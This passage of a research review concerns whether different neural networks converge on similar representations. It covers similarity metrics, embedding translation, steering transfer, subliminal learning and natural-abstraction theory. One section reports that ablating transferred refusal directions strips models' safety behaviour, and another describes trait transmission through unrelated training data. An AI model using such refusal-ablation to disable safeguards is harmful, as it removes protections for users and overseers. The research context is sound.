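after they had put both networks' distances on a common scale. With τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network as in the other counts for half. With τ = 0.01, a mismatch of only 1 percent reduces the weight to 0.37, and a mismatch of 5 percent reduces it to less than 0.01.

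At τ = 0.01, the average scores fell to 5.8 percent of their original level for neighbors and 5.5 percent for tree links. Some fall was inevitable because a stricter rule can only lower the weights, and few people would expect two networks to match to within 1 percent. The change in the trend is more informative. As You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances, the advantage of larger models over smaller ones shrank, both locally and globally. The same happened with video and text. This supports the finding that networks increasingly agree about which inputs belong together but much less about how far apart they are.

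Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence from the trees is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree must contain the link from every input to its nearest neighbor. If it left one out, adding that link and removing a longer one would make the tree shorter. These nearest-neighbor links made up about 85 percent of each tree in their tests, and about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1, so the two would be expected to rise together. In nearly all pairs, networks did share more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing grows with model size.

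### Why the studies disagree

Shi and colleagues argue that the earlier studies reached different conclusions partly because they used tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first must also pass the second. If two networks have identical distances between all inputs, they must also rank those distances in the same order, which means every input must have the same neighbors in both. The reverse implications don't hold. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 1, 4 and 9 in another have the same order, so the neighbors are the same, but CKA can still be low. Shi and colleagues arrange such tests in a lattice, a partial ordering that can also include tests like the spanning tree, which is neither stronger nor weaker than mKNN.

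In this scheme, the Platonic hypothesis concerns the strongest test, since the idealized networks in its mathematical argument agree on all distances. Its main evidence came from mKNN, one of the weaker tests, so that evidence could be sound even if the hypothesis were false.

Shi and colleagues found that vision and language models rank distances differently. In a typical pair, allowing any stretching of distances that preserved their order explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the mismatch than a straight-line adjustment did.

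They also repeated the experiment with test sets growing from 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures. With k = 10, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap fell much less between vision models, and hardly at all between language models that differed only in their random starting weights. This agrees with what Koepke and colleagues measured. Shi and colleagues add that an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall comes from measuring agreement on finer distinctions. The fall still matters, because the original score could not have shown whether networks agreed on those distinctions.

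Their most consequential objection concerns null calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's representations effectively use. If a layer spreads its variation evenly over p directions in one network and q in the other, the chance level is

√(p × q) / (n − 1)

The chance level varies from layer to layer, which causes a problem when researchers report the best match over all layers. The best match with the real captions may come from a layer with a low chance level, while the best match with shuffled captions tends to come from the layer with the highest. If these are different layers, calibration corrects the score of one by the chance level of the other.

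Suppose a small model's best real match is 0.5 and a large model's is 0.6, both at layers with a threshold of 0.1, and the highest threshold at any layer is 0.2 in the small model and 0.5 in the large one. Calibrating the matching layers alone gives 0.44 for the small model and 0.56 for the large one. Calibrating the maximum over all layers gives 0.38 for the small model and 0.20 for the large one, so the large model now appears less similar even though the networks haven't changed.

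Shi and colleagues found that this happens with real models. They measured how the best CKA score changed with size in four families of language models. A value of 1 means that similarity always rose with size, and −1 that it always fell:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
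| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

They had predicted the drop for LLaMA-1 from measurements of single models. They had also predicted a drop for Pythia, but it did not occur. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that it remains open whether the overall geometry of networks is converging.

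The comparison included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The two studies also seem to conflict on the effect of calibrating unbiased CKA. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should make little difference, and it made little difference in the four families. But Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. They calculated the correlation across all model pairs, while Shi and colleagues looked within families, which may explain the difference.

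Null calibration, done here by shuffling the captions, is still a sound way to test whether two networks have anything in common beyond chance. The objection applies to using the size of the calibrated score to rank models whose chance levels differ.

The trend in shared neighbors (mKNN) was the one that had remained after the other corrections, but even it depended on a routine choice. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme values from the representations before scaling them to equal length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the trimming and compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend went from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers one model family at one depth.

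### What the networks might have in common

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, consider the evidence of convergence overwhelming but see "no consensus yet" on what networks are converging to. Their proposed answer is that each object has a small number of attributes out of a very large set, and a network represents the object roughly by adding up one direction for each attribute. For example, a network might represent a dog as the sum of directions for "animal", "furry" and "pet".

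Two networks can represent attributes with different directions and weights, but a dog has the same attributes in both. Objects that share many attributes will then be neighbors in either network, while the overall geometry can differ because the weights do. This would explain why neighborhoods agree better than distances. It also offers a different explanation for why similarity rises with width. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that calculations with random numbers carry over to real networks, and suggest that wider networks have room to keep the directions for different attributes closer to right angles, so that they interfere with each other less. If so, some of the rise in similarity may be real.

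They tested the proposal using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a representation down into a few active features. These features were often more alike across models than the original representations were. They also reasoned that networks should agree more about things that appeared more often in their training data. Language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into representations for uses such as search, did agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√(word frequency), as it would if it came from ordinary sampling error. By that rule, a word 100 times rarer has ten times as much noise.

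This explanation predicts where similarity should be strong and where it should be weak, which measurement alone had not done. It also suggests that an average over ordinary inputs, such as Wikipedia pictures, will overstate how well networks agree about the rare inputs that often matter most for a safety claim.

### Reading an unexplained trend

These studies examine models that other people have already trained. The size, width, depth and amount of training data of such models usually increase together, so researchers cannot tell which of them makes representations more alike. The models also learn from overlapping parts of the internet. Koepke and colleagues think this overlap is enough to explain why networks agree on broad categories. If they are right, the agreement might not extend to subjects that the internet covers poorly. Networks that represent their inputs alike can also reason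 differently.

These measurements are more useful for refuting claims than for establishing them. The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 is strong evidence that one vision model and one language model do not share fine distinctions. A high score would be harder to interpret, because nobody has shown how much overlap is enough for any practical purpose. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no true scale to compare a score with. The boiler inspectors had an easier task because they tested boilers with pressure, the same quantity that could burst them.

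The four critical studies all appeared in 2026 and all used the original 1,024 captioned pictures. By the end of that year, the competing accounts of what different models have in common were a shared model of reality, shared neighborhoods, shared coarse categories, and shared links without shared distances. There were also good reasons to regard the question about overall geometry as open. The disagreement was mostly about how many neighbors to count, how large a collection to search, which layers to compare, and what to subtract for chance. A tested explanation would help settle these choices by predicting which features of a representation should converge.

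Scaling laws are also unexplained, but they have held up better. Developers agree on the loss as the measure, and each new model provides another test of the curve. The similarity trend has had neither an agreed measure nor regular tests, and when Koepke and colleagues extended it to newer models, it largely failed to hold on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The field deserves credit for making these corrections quickly. Researchers shared their data and code, and changed one part of the analysis at a time to see what the result depended on, as Rahimi and Recht had urged. But anyone who had based a safety claim on the 2024 result would have had to rewrite it several times in 2026, even though the networks in the original study had not changed.

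## Experiments that act on similar representations instead of measuring them

Two networks can have identical representations but use them differently, and a similarity score cannot measure that difference. Suppose both represent an animal by its size and tameness, but one uses tameness to predict whether the animal would make a good pet, and the other uses size to predict how big a cage it needs. Adding 1 to the tameness value in both networks as they run changes only the first network's output.

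Researchers call such a change an intervention. They may add a list of numbers to a layer's representation (steering) or remove one direction from it (ablation). They can also build a tool inside one model and try it in another. This is a stronger test than a similarity score because it involves a prediction about behavior that could be wrong.

### Similar representations and different reasoning

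In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They sorted the problems by how many of a core group of 14 models solved them. If models converge because they are all getting closer to reality, their representations should be most alike on the problems they solve. Instead, the average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The overlap between lists of nearest neighbors showed the same pattern.

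Usama and Chang suspect that models look more alike on hard problems because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words in its input. On hard problems the models spread this weight more evenly, so each computes something closer to an average of the whole text, which would look similar in any model. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. Mathematics was an exception, where the models were less alike on hard problems (a CKA of 0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

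Similarity was also higher in earlier layers. It averaged 0.875 before the point where a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. The models apparently encoded the problems in similar ways but produced their answers differently.

A CKA score of 0.9 is not strong evidence of agreement here. With about 200 problems in each group (n) and networks about 3,000 numbers wide (d), the chance formula d / (n + d) gives a CKA of 0.94 for purely random numbers, though real representations have lower chance levels. The neighbor lists are better evidence for the difference between hard and easy problems, because their chance level is only about 0.025.

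Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design, and that training makes them less similar. Untrained networks also had more neighbor overlap (0.592 against 0.435). But in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that neighbor overlap rose with training in the one pair of models he checked, from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. CKA was again higher for the untrained networks, at about 0.8 against 0.01, which he attributes to a few extremely large values in the trained ones. Whether training makes neighborhoods more alike may therefore depend on the models and on how researchers extract the representations.

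Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. They then intervened by removing the directions the classifier relied on, which changed only 1.5 percent of answers, or 5.5 percent in a larger test. They infer that the models share this information but hardly use it. This is a fair reading, but a model can produce an answer without representing whether that answer is correct. Removing a concept the problem requires, such as a quantity in a calculation, would test shared reasoning better.

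### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Different text-embedding models turn the same passage into unrelated lists of numbers, called embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's without having been trained on any passage embedded by both.

Jha and colleagues trained the program on a million embeddings from each model, using different passages for each. The program converts embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's format. Its training imposes three main requirements. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail. An embedding translated there and back should return to where it started. Passages whose embeddings were close together should stay close together after translation. When they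 dropped either the round-trip or the closeness requirement, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 percent to zero.

Accuracy here means how often a passage's translated embedding was closest, out of 8,192 candidates, to the target model's own embedding of that passage. For models built on different base networks, it was between 82 and 100 percent. Without translation, it was zero. This is much better evidence of shared structure than an overlap of two neighbors in ten, because the program used only the shape of each collection. The method is unreliable, though. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs, and accuracy was 1 percent when they used 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million.

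The program was trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia. It also worked well on tweets, but on medical records its accuracy in translating between different base networks fell to between 1 and 60 percent. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 84 percent to 1 percent while the average cosine similarity between the translated and true embeddings only fell from 0.83 to 0.82, so the similarity score alone would not have revealed the failure. Medical records are probably so similar to one another that a small error is enough to pick out the wrong patient.

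Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, was also uneven, with accuracies from 0 to 72 percent. Even with imperfect translations, Jha and colleagues recovered information about up to 80 percent of a set of company emails from the embeddings alone for some pairs of models, so a stolen database of embeddings may be nearly as sensitive as the texts. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, a 2026 follow-up, applies a related method to brain recordings, learning a rotation from one person's recordings to another's without matched examples.

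### Moving steering directions between models

Several groups have transferred steering directions between language models, mostly between models of different sizes in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions that change the language of a model's replies between Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes steering a Llama model with 8 billion weights using directions from models with 1 billion and 3 billion. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also used small models to steer larger ones.

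The largest test so far is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, who used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. One of their tools was the refusal direction, which is a model's average representation of harmful requests minus its average representation of harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they gave both models the same prompts and used linear regression to learn a translation from one model's representations to the other's. They then translated the first model's refusal direction, added it to the second model, and calculated

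recovery = (effect of the carried direction − effect of none) / (effect of the model's own direction − effect of none)

If a model's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 80 percent and the carried one raises them to 40 percent, recovery is 50 percent. They also carried directions that pick out correct answers to multiple-choice questions:

| Prompts used to learn the translation | Refusal | Science questions | TruthfulQA questions |
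| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the relevant kind | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| (Random direction, for comparison) | 1% | −150% | −6% |

A negative value means that the model did worse with the transferred direction than with no intervention. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough for an average recovery of 102 percent, although one random draw of prompts recovered only 44 percent. Transfer worked as well between model families as within them. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights steered one with 70 billion at 101 percent of the full effect.

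Armstrong and colleagues also explain why the prompts matter so much. Their type of regression has a penalty, λ, that holds down coefficients the data do not support. In the simplest case, where a direction varies independently of the others, the translation carries over only this share of it:

share carried = s / (s + λ)

Here s is the total squared variation of the prompts along that direction. The translation carries 99 percent if s is 99 times λ, half if s equals λ, and nothing if the prompts never vary along that direction. Mathematics problems are all harmless, so they vary little along the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a translation learned from them carries little of that difference.

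They used this to derive a coverage score that needs no labels from the target model. Average recovery was 99 percent when coverage for refusal was at least 0.95, and recovery was 4 percent when coverage was below 0.8. The score predicts when a transfer will fail, which gives the kind of tested explanation that similarity measurements have lacked, but it doesn't predict which pairs of models correspond well. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that convergence is better described as agreement "within the regions a map has seen".

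The practical benefit of carrying a tool from one model to another depends on the tool. Carrying a refusal direction has none, because a developer could build one directly in the second model from the same 32 prompts and get 97 percent of the full effect. Ablating carried directions can also remove safeguards. When Armstrong and colleagues did this, a safety classifier flagged 33 to 54 percent of the models' responses to harmful requests as unsafe, up from 6 to 8 percent. An attacker would need access to the model's internal numbers to do the same, and could use that access to find the model's own refusal direction anyway.

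### From words to pictures

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether different models respond similarly to similar pushes. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's set of directions into another's. A rotation cannot stretch or skew a set, so it works only if the two sets already have nearly the same shape.

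They fitted the rotation on some words and tested it on others. Between language models, the rotation was good at reproducing the side effects of steering. For example, steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The side effects had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those from the receiving model's own direction, or 0.85 when an unrestricted linear translation replaced the rotation.

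They also carried directions from language models into a model that answers questions about pictures. In one test, they showed it two photographs of a dog side by side and added the direction for "elephant" minus "dog" to the left half only. Across many tests with different objects, the model named the new object in the altered half 92 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent without the added direction.

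That model had learned from pictures and text together, and image classifiers trained without text were a harder case. A carried direction multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20, while the classifier's own direction multiplied them by several hundred thousand. On the logarithmic scale that Murphy and Brostow use, the carried direction had 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own. About two-thirds of this increase also went to closely related categories, which fits the earlier finding that vision and language models share coarse categories better than fine ones.

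DINOv2, the vision model used in much of the research on similarity, failed this test. It learned from unlabeled pictures, so Murphy and Brostow had to add a simple classifier to give it categories. Its representations resemble those of language models, but its directions for raising each category matched the language models' directions less well than the directions from a comparison network with random layers did.

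### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a direction that researchers use to read a concept from a representation, for example to detect whether a statement is true. The direction that changes the concept can be different. Suppose the first number in a representation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the concept exactly, so the best probe is the direction (1, −1). But changing the concept requires changing only the first number. Steering along the probe would put part of the change into the second number, which is only noise.

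This happens in real models. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary regression lay at 85 to 90 degrees to directions trained to change the same information, while probes fitted with a suitable penalty lay within 30 degrees of them. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), steering with the best probe for truthfulness had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the difference between the average representations of true and false statements.

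Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes and steering directions between three language models from different families. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of their performance above chance, while steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. The probe did better in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. They learned the translations between models from neutral text, and these translations fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well, so some of the loss may come from the coverage problem that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

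Cárdenas Piepereit found a wider gap when he trained a small network to translate one model's representation of a question into another's. For three pairs of models, the network picked out the right question from 20 about half the time. He then inserted the translated representation while the second model was writing. The resulting text resembled the right question more often than in a comparison with the wrong one for only one pair (23 percent of trials against none). The success rate for the other two pairs was zero. With 30 trials per pair, this is weak evidence of a general limit, but it shows that a translation can identify the right representation and still fail to change the output as intended.

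Other failures show why these experiments need to compare against random directions. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 2026 study by Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behavior across four model families and found that it changed behavior, but only about as much as random directions did. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that in a study by Agarwal, transferred directions succeeded 71.0 percent of the time against a baseline of 65.7 percent, but the advantage of cross-model steering was not statistically significant.

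### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these transfers used a translation that researchers had deliberately fitted. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait can pass between models without one. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes starts naming the cat as its favorite animal, even though the numbers contain no reference to cats.

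Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. A network with a single layer shows why a shared start matters. Its output is w·x, where w is its weights and x is an input. Suppose the teacher began with the same weights as the student and then changed by d. On any input, their outputs differ by d·x, and one step of gradient descent moves the student by

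step = η (d·x) x

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is η (d·x)², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, training on the teacher's output either moves the student towards the teacher's new trait or has no effect on it. If the student started with different weights, the difference in outputs also includes unrelated differences between the two networks, and the step may move the student towards the trait or away from it.

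Later experiments found exceptions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common, mostly using small Pythia models with 160 million weights. They counted the runs in which the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any comparison student did:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase in those runs |
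| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference in Pythia and a smaller one in OLMo models. Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that matched only those frequencies, and in Pythia these kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect.

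The pattern also holds in larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. A possible reason, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the direction for a trait has a similar effect in two versions of one model but not in models from different families.

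Armstrong and colleagues used the same Qwen and Llama models and found that refusal directions, suitably translated, transferred between the families at full strength. The two results are compatible because models from different families can arrange concepts similarly but in different coordinates, and number sequences do not provide the translation between them. We can therefore learn little about what independently trained models have in common from what transfers easily between copies of one model.

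### Small changes that separate classifiers from people

Image classifiers and people usually agree on what an ordinary photograph shows. But someone with access to a classifier can search for tiny pixel changes that make it label an image as, for example, a toaster when people still see an apple. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on how different minds come to share concepts, concludes that the classifier's concept differs somewhat from the human one, and that the two overlap on natural images but quickly diverge when someone searches for images that fool the classifier.

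A change chosen to mislead a classifier can move its score far more than a random change of the same size. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A simple classifier might compute its score for "toaster" by multiplying each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Suppose someone changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all add up and the score moves by 5.9, nearly 400 times as much. People would hardly see either change. A classifier could therefore pass millions of tests with random noise and still fail as soon as someone chooses the noise deliberately.

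The essay suggests that a better design might bring a classifier's concepts closer to people's. Its main example is a classifier by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that examines each picture at several resolutions at once. According to the essay, the changes that fooled this classifier made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the search added a dark outline and used the white areas as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and gave it spikes. This looked like evidence that classifiers will learn human-like visual concepts if they have to recognize things at every scale. However, a later re-evaluation found the classifier much less robust than it had first appeared. Finding some changes that made sense to people also could not show that all of them do, because a stronger search may find others that don't.

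The successful transfers between models were not tested with a search of this kind. Text embeddings carried over between models trained on text. Directions for refusal, sentiment and correct answers carried over between language models of up to 72 billion weights, once a translation had been learned from relevant prompts. Directions for objects carried over partially between language models and image classifiers. In each case the researchers tested on ordinary questions, documents, words or photographs and did not look for inputs that would break the correspondence, so the optimization pressure was close to zero.

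A harder test would be to transfer a truthfulness probe to a second model and then search for false statements that the probe scores as true. Researchers could run the same search on the second model's own probe to tell whether a weakness comes from the translation or affects all such probes. Training the model to score well on the probe would be an even harder test, because the model's representations could then change as well as its inputs.

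## What a theory of abstraction proves so far

If a search for inputs that break a correspondence finds none, a stronger search still might. A theorem could show whether the correspondence holds for every input, including in models nobody has built yet, if the theorem's assumptions are true. The best-known attempt to prove such a theorem comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis.

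### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, predicting a sled's speed requires its weight, the slope and the slipperiness of the snow, but not the position of every molecule. The second claim is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. The third is that many other kinds of mind will converge on the same summaries.

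He describes the first two claims as empirical and the third, convergence, as mathematical, though convergence is also partly empirical. A theorem can establish that any learner of a certain type must form certain concepts, but whether a given network is of that type is an empirical question, and the similarity measurements of 2024 to 2026 bear on it.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supports the claim about people by observing that small children learn a new word from a few examples. Five yes-or-no answers can single out one of at most 2⁵ = 32 candidate meanings, so a child must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropologists who studied traditional navigation in the Pacific had the same kind of brain as the sailors and looked at the same sea, but they struggled to understand how the sailors followed a voyage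 by picturing a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some took the island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary.

Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are discrete. No other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to snow, for example, so two people who both have the concept mean the same thing by it. He does not claim that every mind uses every natural abstraction, since people on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow. His narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether a particular AI system has a given concept at all.

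### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it satisfies two conditions. Mediation means that, for someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

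Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias (its probability of landing heads) in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have about 700 too, give or take 20. But someone who knew that the bias was 0.7 would learn nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The bias is also approximately redundant, because the two batches give nearly the same estimate of it. The share of heads in each batch has a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016.

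Other variables fail one condition or the other:

| Variable | Makes the batches independent? | Same answer from either batch? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Nearly |
| The full record of the first batch | Yes | No |
| Whether a batch came out mostly heads | No | Usually |

The full record contains too much because it includes the exact order of flips in the first batch, which cannot be determined from the second. The majority is not enough to distinguish a coin with a bias of 0.6 from one with a bias of 0.9, since both give mostly heads.

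Even the bias is only an approximate natural latent, because it has endless decimals and no batch can determine them all. Rounding it to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover, but coins with biases of 0.70 and 0.74 then get the same label. Batches from the second coin tend to have 40 more heads, so the batches are no longer quite independent given the label. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate in this way. Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Each small region gives almost the same reading, and given the temperature, the motions of molecules in well-separated regions are nearly independent.

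### Why such a concept must translate

The central theorem is that any redundant variable R is a function of any mediating variable M. When M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the R calculated from X₁ must be independent of the R calculated from X₂. But the two results always agree, and independent results can always agree only if they never vary. If R were "yes" 70 percent of the time, two independent results would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time. So each value of M allows only one value of R, which makes R a function of M.

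The theorem tolerates errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure as entropy. Entropy, H, is uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit and a certainty has none. In the approximate version,

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once someone knows M, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about R that remains after seeing just one of them. In the worked example, R is whether the first batch came out mostly heads, and M is the bias, with every bias equally likely in advance. The mediation error ε_med is zero. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04.

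Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, because his model has to account for everything that connects the two observations. Alice's latent must then be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. If Bob's is also natural, each is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information.

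They also prove the converse. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. To guarantee translation in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Under these assumptions, natural latents are the only ones certain to translate. The result shows which concepts an agent with an unknown design must have, which similarity scores don't.

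The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Each must have a latent that accounts for all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. A natural latent also has to exist, and often none does. An exact one exists only when X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either one alone. The error bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for instance by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each.

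A small error in bits does not rule out rare failures, because entropy, like the loss, is an average. If Bob's latent determines Alice's perfectly except in one situation out of 1,000, where it is no better than a coin toss, the error is only 0.001 bits.

The theorem establishes only that a translation exists, not that two networks will look alike. Encrypting a file with a fixed key preserves all of its information, so by this standard the file and its encrypted copy are the same variable. Yet comparing distances or nearest neighbors would find nothing in common between a collection of files and their encrypted copies. Similarity scores therefore do not directly test the theorem, and low scores would not refute it.

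### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas people and networks use many concepts at different levels of generality. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *Condensation* introduces and compares to Wentworth's work, deals with collections of latent variables. *Elementary condensation* summarizes the theory's main claim as being that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. As with natural latents, the agents have to start from some common ground. *Condensation and relevance* gives the example of readings from scientific instruments.

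The theory scores a model by how much an agent must retrieve to describe any part of the data. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of two random bits, one shared between them and one private. An agent that stores the three bits separately must retrieve two of them to describe X₁, which is the minimum because X₁ has two bits of entropy. An agent that stores all three in one lump must retrieve all three. Both agents need three bits to describe X₁ and X₂ together, so the first agent's better organization makes a difference only in the smaller task.

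*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* applies the score to 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model with separate variables for the cluster centers and group centers comes close to the minimum for most sets of points. A model that generates all the points from one list of random numbers does well only on the full set. If two models have perfect scores, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the corresponding concepts in the other. Wentworth and Lorell's result about two natural latents is a special case of this.

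This is closer to how people think, but realistic examples are hard to find. *Research directions in condensation*, a survey of open problems, illustrates the theory with sums of dice rolls and asks for examples that are "a bit less artificial". A picture of a tree shows one difficulty. A model might use one variable for the tree's overall position and shape and others for its branches. The agreement theorem works best when the scales are far apart, so that an observer can work out the tree's shape without looking at any particular branch, but big branches are part of that shape.

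The survey also considers a random walk, a path that goes up or down at random at each step. Two agents can summarize the same path by recording its height at different moments, and neither choice is wrong. The survey predicts that, at best, a few variables in one agent's model will nearly determine each variable in the other's. If many real concepts behave like this, two minds could understand the same thing without sharing any concept.

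### When two networks give the same answers

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems concern ideal reasoners, and neither the size of a neural network nor its training plays any part in them. Theorists have proved more specific results about the last step of a language model. The model turns a text x into a list of numbers, f(x), and has another list, g(y), for each possible next word y. It gives each word a probability in proportion to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where the dot stands for the inner product, as in CKA. Hence, for any reference word y₀,

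log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models give identical probabilities, the right-hand sides must be identical too. If the lists also vary in every direction and have the same length in both models, these equations determine f(x) up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation, stretch or skew, that is the same for every text. Theorists call this an identifiability result. It derives the internal representation from behavior alone, which is what someone making a safety argument would want, but separately trained models never behave identically.

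Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly identical behavior is not enough. They measured the difference in behavior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log probability over the outputs and gives little weight to unlikely ones. Suppose two classifiers look at a picture of a truck:

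| Label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck | 99.9899% | 99.9899% |
| Automobile | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Horse | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

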